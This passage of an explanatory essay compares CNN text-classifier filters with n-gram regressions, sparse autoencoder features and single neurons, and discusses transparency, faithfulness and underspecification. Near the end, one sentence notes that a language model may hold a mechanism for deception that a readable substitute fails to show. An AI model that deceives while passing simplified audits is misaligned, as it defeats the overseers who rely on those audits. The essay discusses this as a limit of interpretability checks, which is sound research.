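| Linear classifier on activations | 0.940 |
| Asking a language model | 0.929 |
| SAE feature chosen with the training texts | 0.917 |
| Word counts | 0.914 |
| SAE feature chosen by its existing label | 0.695 |

The last row tests the labels. A feature often failed to distinguish texts written to fit its label from other texts, while another feature, chosen using its highest activation in each training text, did far better. Wu and colleagues attribute part of the failure to automatic labels that describe single tokens and leave out broader ideas.

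A single well-chosen feature therefore did as well as a whole vocabulary. But the score for word counts is probably too high. GPT-4o-mini wrote the texts that contained a concept, while most texts without it came from the Gemma models under study, so a classifier could do well by recognising which model had written a text. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the word-count classifier benefits from statistical quirks of generated text. The test set did include some harder cases, in which GPT-4o-mini used a related word in a different sense. Repeating the comparison on texts by human writers, with 2-grams and 3-grams added, would give a much better measure of how well readable phrases detect concepts.

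### Discovering a concept nobody has named

Peng and colleagues accept these results but argue that they concern only detection, where the researcher looks for a known concept. They think SAEs are much better suited to discovery, where the researcher has texts and an outcome and looks for concepts that predict the outcome, as Ayers and colleagues did with censored posts. An SAE's reconstructed activations can't contain more information than the originals, so it has no natural advantage in detection, but its features form a long list of candidate concepts that a person can search.

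Errors also do less harm in discovery than in detection, where a feature that misses half of the relevant headlines has failed. Once a feature suggests that headlines expressing surprise get more clicks, annotators can mark the headlines for surprise and test the idea without the SAE. The new annotations will correct for any such headlines the feature missed.

The main evidence comes from Movva and colleagues, many of whom also wrote *Position*. They looked for concepts that predict clicks on headlines, star ratings in Yelp reviews and the speaker's party in congressional speeches. Of 60 hypotheses from the SAE, 45 were statistically significant on held-out texts, compared with at most 24 for any of three other methods. They also built tests with a known answer, much like the Weibo blacklist, by marking a text as positive if it belonged to one of five or 15 chosen topics. They matched the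 recovered concepts one-to-one with the true ones using a correlation matrix, and the SAE's F1 was at least 0.06 higher than the other methods'.

Peng and colleagues add that the SAE's hypotheses outperformed ones based on n-grams. This is the closest result to a comparison with a sparse n-gram model, but a hypothesis such as "mentions being surprised or shocked" covers hundreds of wordings, which gives the SAE the same advantage that filters had over 3-grams. The result also doesn't show how many of the SAE's features amount to a short list of phrases. Regressing each feature on many n-grams at once, as described earlier for filters, would show that.

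Carlson also distinguishes discovering features from measuring known ones, and extends discovery to experiments. If people read one of two messages and then write their reactions, Carlson compares the two groups on each of the 10,000 indicators. At the usual 5% level, about 500 would differ by chance alone, so the method instead limits the probability of k or more false discoveries, where the researcher chooses k. Several hundred texts can be enough because the SAE has already learned its features from other text, whereas a CNN would have to learn its filters from those few hundred.

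Topic models give a third comparison with word counts. *Model Directions, Not Words* (2025) replaced the counts with sparse autoencoder features and performed comparably to existing topic models on standard benchmarks, and clearly better on short texts and abstract subjects. *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models* (2025) describes each feature by a distribution over words and merges related features into broader topics.

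The difference between known and unknown concepts could explain these results, but so could the choice of methods that SAE features were compared with. In the detection studies, the strongest alternatives didn't have to be readable. In hypothesis generation, every method has to produce a statement that a person can understand, which rules out a linear classifier on raw activations. SAE features may do well there mainly because the alternatives are weaker. That advantage is still useful to someone who needs a readable description of a classifier.

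### Features from different training runs

An SAE starts from random weights, just as a CNN does, so its features can differ between runs. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, which compares such runs, reports that individual features can change even when the spaces spanned by groups of features recur. Carlson is more optimistic. He notes that features recur to some degree across different kinds of model, and argues that a researcher would be unlikely to get a desired result by trying one SAE after another.

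Only some features recur when an SAE is retrained from another seed, so any particular feature might not. Public SAEs can hide this problem because everyone who downloads the same one gets the same features, so a second study can reproduce a finding about a feature that would disappear with retraining. Before reporting that a feature has no n-gram counterpart, a researcher should check that it has a counterpart in an SAE trained from another seed.

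### Whether a single neuron has one meaning

SAEs became popular partly because a model's own neurons seemed unreadable. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic (2023) wrote that the neuron "turns out not to be a natural unit for human understanding", because many neurons respond to unrelated inputs, as some of Jacovi and colleagues' filters do. The standard explanation, called superposition, is that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neuron to represent unrelated concepts.

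*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) challenged this view. Based on preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, and counting positive and negative activations separately, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job. Another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. He thinks most apparent mixtures arise when a neuron's job gradually expands. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". An n-gram could match that neuron at any one stage but would miss part of what it ended up detecting.

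The estimate depends on how strong an activation must be to be included, and on what counts as a single function. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, also fires weakly on other voyages and steam engines. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns against treating the percentages as precise.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested related claims on another Qwen model. They found that most neurons have a single role or one dominant role, though some are mixed. Given a neuron's description, a language model could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage. However, the test compared activating passages with random text, which is much easier than distinguishing them from near misses.

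Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, get a similar result by looking at what a neuron contributes to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron fires on two questions that have little in common, one about a password-cracking program and the other about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely, as in John the Ripper and the Gospel of John. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

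This standard suits language models better than text CNNs. A filter in a two-class CNN has a single output weight, so it can only push the prediction one way. The Yelp filter that responded to both strong praise and "can't go wrong" would easily meet the standard, because both raise the probability of a positive review. But replacing that filter with n-grams would still require both families of phrases. A neuron with one role in the output can therefore need many unrelated phrases to describe when it fires, and a comparison with n-grams depends on those phrases.

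Even when individual neurons are readable, there can be too many to read. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of the activations they studied and found that the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. A reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), applied the same limit on the rise in loss to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number of neurons needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The author has not yet tested the 90% estimate but plans to do so next.

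SAEs don't necessarily give shorter explanations, though. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons are as sparse a set of features as an SAE's. Neurons also need no additional training, and all researchers studying the same model have the same ones. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap selected neurons for detecting harmful text by reading what makes them fire and what they contribute to the output. These neurons generally did better than a keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

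## What agreement and disagreement show about transparency

Even if every filter in a CNN had a close n-gram counterpart, whether the CNN is transparent would depend on what "transparent" means. Lipton (2016) argued in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that people use the word for at least three different properties. A feature comparison mainly provides evidence about one of them.

### Three senses of transparency

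- Simulatability: a person can take in the whole model and work out its prediction for a given input in a reasonable time.
- Decomposability: each input, weight and calculation has an intuitive meaning.
- Algorithmic transparency: people understand the training procedure, for example well enough to prove that it reaches a unique solution.

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still sorts models by these three properties.

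A feature comparison mainly concerns decomposability. A pooled activation starts out as an unlabelled number, and a well-tested match with an n-gram gives it a meaning.

A match between the two models' features doesn't make the CNN simulatable. To simulate the 3-gram model for the consumer complaints, a person looks for 14 phrases and adds up their weights. In the CNN, a complaint of 250 tokens has 246 windows, and scoring each with 16 filters of 640 weights takes about 2.5 million multiplications, not counting BERT's. If the features match, adding up the phrase weights may give nearly the same answer as the CNN, but a person who does this is simulating the n-gram model. Researchers can measure how well this works by giving people the phrase list and new documents and asking them to predict the CNN's output. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) reports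 a similar test that used multiple-choice questions about mathematical formulas, and notes that no standard protocol exists.

Matching features provide no evidence of algorithmic transparency. All solutions of the L1-penalised regression make the same predictions, but nobody has a comparable guarantee for the CNN, whose filters depend on random starting weights.

Lipton also argued that linear models are not always more transparent than neural networks. A regression on 100,000 n-grams is too big for a person to simulate, and its weights can be misleading. In a model of flu risk, for example, the weight for vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. *Transforming User Defined Criteria into Explainable Indicators* (2026) reports a linear regression on Amazon software reviews that gave negative weights to a review's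 expertise and specificity. An n-gram match can therefore identify what a filter responds to without explaining why either model gives it a particular weight.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's faithfulness from its plausibility, which is how convincing people find it. They argue that people can't judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge wouldn't need the explanation.

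They illustrate this with an imaginary system that highlights random content words when a model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions because they would trust the model more when the explanation looked sensible. But the highlighted words would have nothing to do with how the model reached its prediction.

N-grams are usually plausible explanations because they are real phrases that predict the outcome. The doctors who rated phrases from hospital notes were judging plausibility. Correlations, surrogates and interventions don't depend on whether anyone finds a phrase sensible, so they are better evidence of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg add that tests of faithfulness shouldn't use the correct labels, because an explanation has to account for a model's mistakes too. An n-gram description of a CNN should therefore be scored against the CNN's predictions.

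They also warn that claims that a model is "inherently interpretable" need checking. Han and colleagues, for instance, classed logistic regression as interpretable and CNNs as black boxes based only on model type.

Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explanation can be perfectly faithful, and recommend measuring degrees of faithfulness for particular tasks or kinds of input. There is still no accepted way to do this, according to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025). One proposal comes from Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, written at Guide Labs, a company that builds such models. Their definition requires that

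|observed change − predicted change| ≤ tolerance

for a specified set of interventions. If an n-gram description predicts that deleting a phrase will lower the CNN's total by 1.3, and the total falls by 1.5, the error is 0.2. The interventions must also produce inputs of a kind that the model's training covered, which rules out many crude deletions.

### Four possible results

| Features | Performance | What this suggests | Check that could overturn it |
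|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | Equal | The n-grams describe the CNN well on this kind of text and could replace it | Test both models on edited text and on text from another source |
| Agree | CNN better | The filters do more than detect the matching n-grams | Refit the n-gram weights without the L1 penalty |
| Differ | Equal | More than one set of features can predict the outcome | Retrain both models several times to see which features recur |
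| Differ | CNN better | The CNN uses information missing from these n-grams | Give the regression better readable features |

Real comparisons rarely fit one row exactly. In the study by Ayers and colleagues, the complaints are closest to the third row and the Weibo posts to the fourth, though both models found some of the same phrases in each dataset.

The case in the second row can occur even though both models end with a weighted sum. If the filters and n-grams had exactly the same values in every document, a regression on the n-grams could predict as well as the CNN. If it predicts worse, either the match is only approximate or the n-gram weights are poor. A correlation of 0.9 leaves 19% of a filter's variance unexplained, which could include its response to paraphrases. The L1 penalty also shrinks the weights it doesn't set to zero, which can make predictions worse even when the regression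 has selected the right phrases. Refitting the regression on those phrases without the penalty removes this shrinkage.

### The case for using the simple model

When the features agree and the two models perform equally well, there is a strong case for using the regression instead of the CNN. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that organisations should make important decisions with readable models, not with opaque models and separate explanations. An explanation that agrees with the opaque model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and even one that almost always agrees may use different features from the model. For example, journalists at ProPublica approximated the COMPAS reoffending score with a linear model that used race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replied that COMPAS might depend on race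 only through its correlation with age and criminal history.

COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but three rules based on age, sex and previous offences predicted arrests about as well in data from one Florida county. Rudin suggested banning opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate readable model exists. A milder proposal would require organisations to report the accuracy of readable alternatives.

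Rudin's argument requires only that the two models be equally accurate. It is stronger if they also learn matching features, because the CNN is then less likely to have found a useful pattern that the regression missed.

Rudin also argued that the more models there are with nearly the best possible accuracy on a dataset, the more likely it is that at least one of them is simple. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) links the number of such models to noise. When the inputs don't fully determine the outcome, complex models fit random variation and do worse on new data, so analysts turn to simpler models, many of which perform about equally well. Rudin accepts that complex neural networks dominate vision and language tasks, where there is little noise.

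Text classifiers can predict noisy or noise-free outcomes. Whether a company answers a complaint on time presumably depends partly on things the complaint doesn't mention, so the similar held-out errors of the CNN and the regression fit Rudin's account. The Weibo blacklist has no such noise, yet n-grams could reproduce it almost perfectly, so a predictable outcome doesn't necessarily require a complex model.

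Researchers still disagree about how often more readable models are less accurate. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) states that accuracy generally falls as readability rises, while *Improving Explanations* (2026) calls the trade-off contentious. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a study of 16 biopharmaceutical tasks in which opaque models were more accurate, but only by a limited amount. *Algorithmic Tradeoffs, Applied NLP, and the State-of-the-Art Fallacy* (2025) reports good results from using topics and a linear regression to relate students' essays to their SAT scores.

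If the CNN is more accurate, the choice between it and the logistic regression depends on how much accuracy people would give up for an explanation. In *HIVE* (2021), a study of image classifiers, participants said they would want a model without explanations to be 6.2% more accurate than one with them in low-risk settings, and 10.9% more accurate in high-risk settings. Those were stated preferences, so people might choose differently in practice.

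The main reply to Rudin in this setting is that a CNN may handle unseen wording better, as in the earlier "I adore" example. Such cases may be too rare in the held-out documents to affect accuracy.

*Augmenting Interpretable Models with LLMs during Training* (2022) gives a linear model a similar ability. A language model turns each n-gram into an embedding e, and training finds one list of numbers w for the whole model. Each n-gram then has the weight

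weight = w · e

A linear model that uses an embedding can also assign weights to n-grams that were not in the training documents. Its prediction is still a sum of n-gram weights, so anyone can look up what a phrase contributes. But the full list may be too long to read, and the embedding doesn't show why an unseen phrase got its weight. Handling new wording is therefore not enough reason to prefer a CNN, though this linear model is less transparent than a list of 16 phrases.

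### Equal accuracy from different features

A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 100 versions of BERT that differed only in random seed. The task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Accuracy on ordinary test data ranged only from 83.4% to 84.4%, but it varied much more on most of the stress tests, which use texts designed to check for particular weaknesses. One stress test used sentence pairs in which shared words no longer helped to predict the answer, and accuracy on it had a rank correlation of only 0.07 with ordinary accuracy.

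If a CNN and a regression can be equally accurate with different features, neither feature list is the definitive explanation of the outcome, though each can still faithfully describe its own model. For example, a list that includes "payday loan" may correctly describe how a regression predicts late responses without showing that payday loans cause them.

Many tests of faithfulness assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg identify this assumption without fully endorsing it. Models that agree on an ordinary test set may still differ on other text, a problem known as underspecification, so agreement on that test set is too weak a basis for applying the assumption.

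One response is to look for features that matter in many good models. *Explain to Question not to Justify* (2024) describes reporting a variable's importance as an interval across such models. In a 2025 essay, Rudin favours a related method that finds many good models on many bootstrap samples and gives a distribution of each variable's importance. A phrase that matters in nearly all the models is a better candidate for an experiment than one that matters in a few. Overlapping n-grams need to be grouped first, because a model can use one in place of another.

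Madsen and colleagues instead fix the readable features before training. They built a language model with a layer of concepts from a library of more than 33,000, so that models from different training runs share the same concepts. The drop in performance was small and did not grow across a thousandfold range of computing power. This approach doesn't help explain an existing CNN, and different runs can still give the concepts different weights.

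Looking inside a single network doesn't fully solve the problem either. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found that different parts of one network could reproduce its behaviour, and that one part could be interpreted in several ways. A text filter has the same problem if, as in the earlier example, a politician's name and title always occur together.

### Five causes of disagreement

A weak baseline or unstable selection can produce a mismatch even if the CNN's features are easy to read, so it makes sense to check for these first. Features other than n-grams can also be readable. *AutoQual* (2025) uses a language model to find features that predict review quality, such as "contains actionable advice". If a CNN outperforms a phrase list but not a regression on features like these, its advantage over the list may come from something people can describe. However, if a language model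 has to decide which reviews contain actionable advice, the regression depends on another opaque model.

If feature selection is unstable, the regression may choose one of several equally useful phrases and the CNN another. Repeating the training shows whether the difference persists. Rudin sees a benefit in having many good models, because experts can choose one they find readable.

Filters that respond to a family of phrases are less of an obstacle to transparency than their low correlations with individual n-grams suggest. If a short list of n-grams predicts such a filter's activation on new documents, the mismatch is mainly that the CNN represents in one feature what the regression splits across several.

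Context is a more serious obstacle, because no list of phrases can fully describe a filter that also responds to text outside its window. A CNN trained on static embeddings would avoid this problem but might be less accurate.

A spurious cue predicts the outcome in one collection of data but not where people will use the model. Rudin describes an X-ray classifier that relied on the word "portable" in the images, which indicated the type of equipment rather than the patient's condition. Either the CNN or the regression may use such a cue, but it is easier to spot in the regression's short list of phrases.

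D'Amour and colleagues distinguish cues that the training data reward from cues that a model picks up only because of arbitrary choices such as the random seed. Retraining the CNN with different seeds helps to tell them apart. If only some versions use a cue, the researcher can choose one that doesn't, but if they all use it, the researcher probably needs different data or an explicit constraint. In a test of models that predict kidney injury, two networks that differed only in their seeds reacted very differently when the researchers shifted the recorded time of day. A model trained without the time of day did equally well on ordinary test data, so removing a cue doesn't necessarily reduce accuracy.

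### Agreement on new kinds of text

The CNN and the logistic regression may disagree on text from another source even when their features and predictions agree on held-out documents. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) compared neural networks with simplified versions of themselves. The simplified versions behaved much like the originals on familiar data but less so on unfamiliar data, such as code in programming languages missing from the training set. The originals often performed better than the simplified versions suggested.

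This is some evidence that a CNN may handle new text better than its n-gram description suggests, though the CNN's advantage may be small. In the *Baszta* comparison of Polish safety classifiers, the transformer's lead over n-gram logistic regression was slightly smaller on text from a different source than on familiar text.

D'Amour and colleagues describe three kinds of stress test, which an analyst could adapt to the complaints as follows:

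- Compare the models separately for mortgages, credit cards and other products.
- Compare them on complaints from a later year or another country.
- Edit individual complaints in ways that shouldn't change the prediction, such as correcting the spelling.

In each case, the analyst would measure each model's accuracy and how often the n-gram description matches the CNN's prediction. Passing one test is weak evidence of passing the others. In the BERT experiment, a model's results on one stress test were usually only weakly related to its results on another.

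### Parts of the CNN that no n-gram tracks

An average correlation across matched filters leaves out unmatched filters. The definition by Madsen and colleagues therefore requires an explanation to account for a minimum share of the prediction and to report the remainder.

Suppose nine of a CNN's 12 filters have n-gram counterparts. Their contributions account for 70% of the variance in the total z, and the n-grams explain 80% of the variance in each contribution. If the contributions are uncorrelated, the n-grams explain only

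0.70 × 0.80 = 0.56

or 56% of the variance in the CNN's total, even though three-quarters of the filters have a match. For correlated filters, the analyst can replace each matched filter's activation with the value that the n-grams predict, set the other filters to their averages, and calculate R² between the new totals and the original ones on held-out documents.

The unexplained part may matter even if it is small. Suppose a bank finds no phrases related to ethnicity in an n-gram description of its complaints classifier. An unmatched filter could still respond to customers' names, and so could a matched filter whose n-gram explains only part of its activation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) makes a similar point about readable substitutes for language models. The original model may contain a mechanism for deception even if researchers find none in the substitute. To check its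 classifier, the bank would need to change the names in real complaints and run the CNN itself on the edited text.
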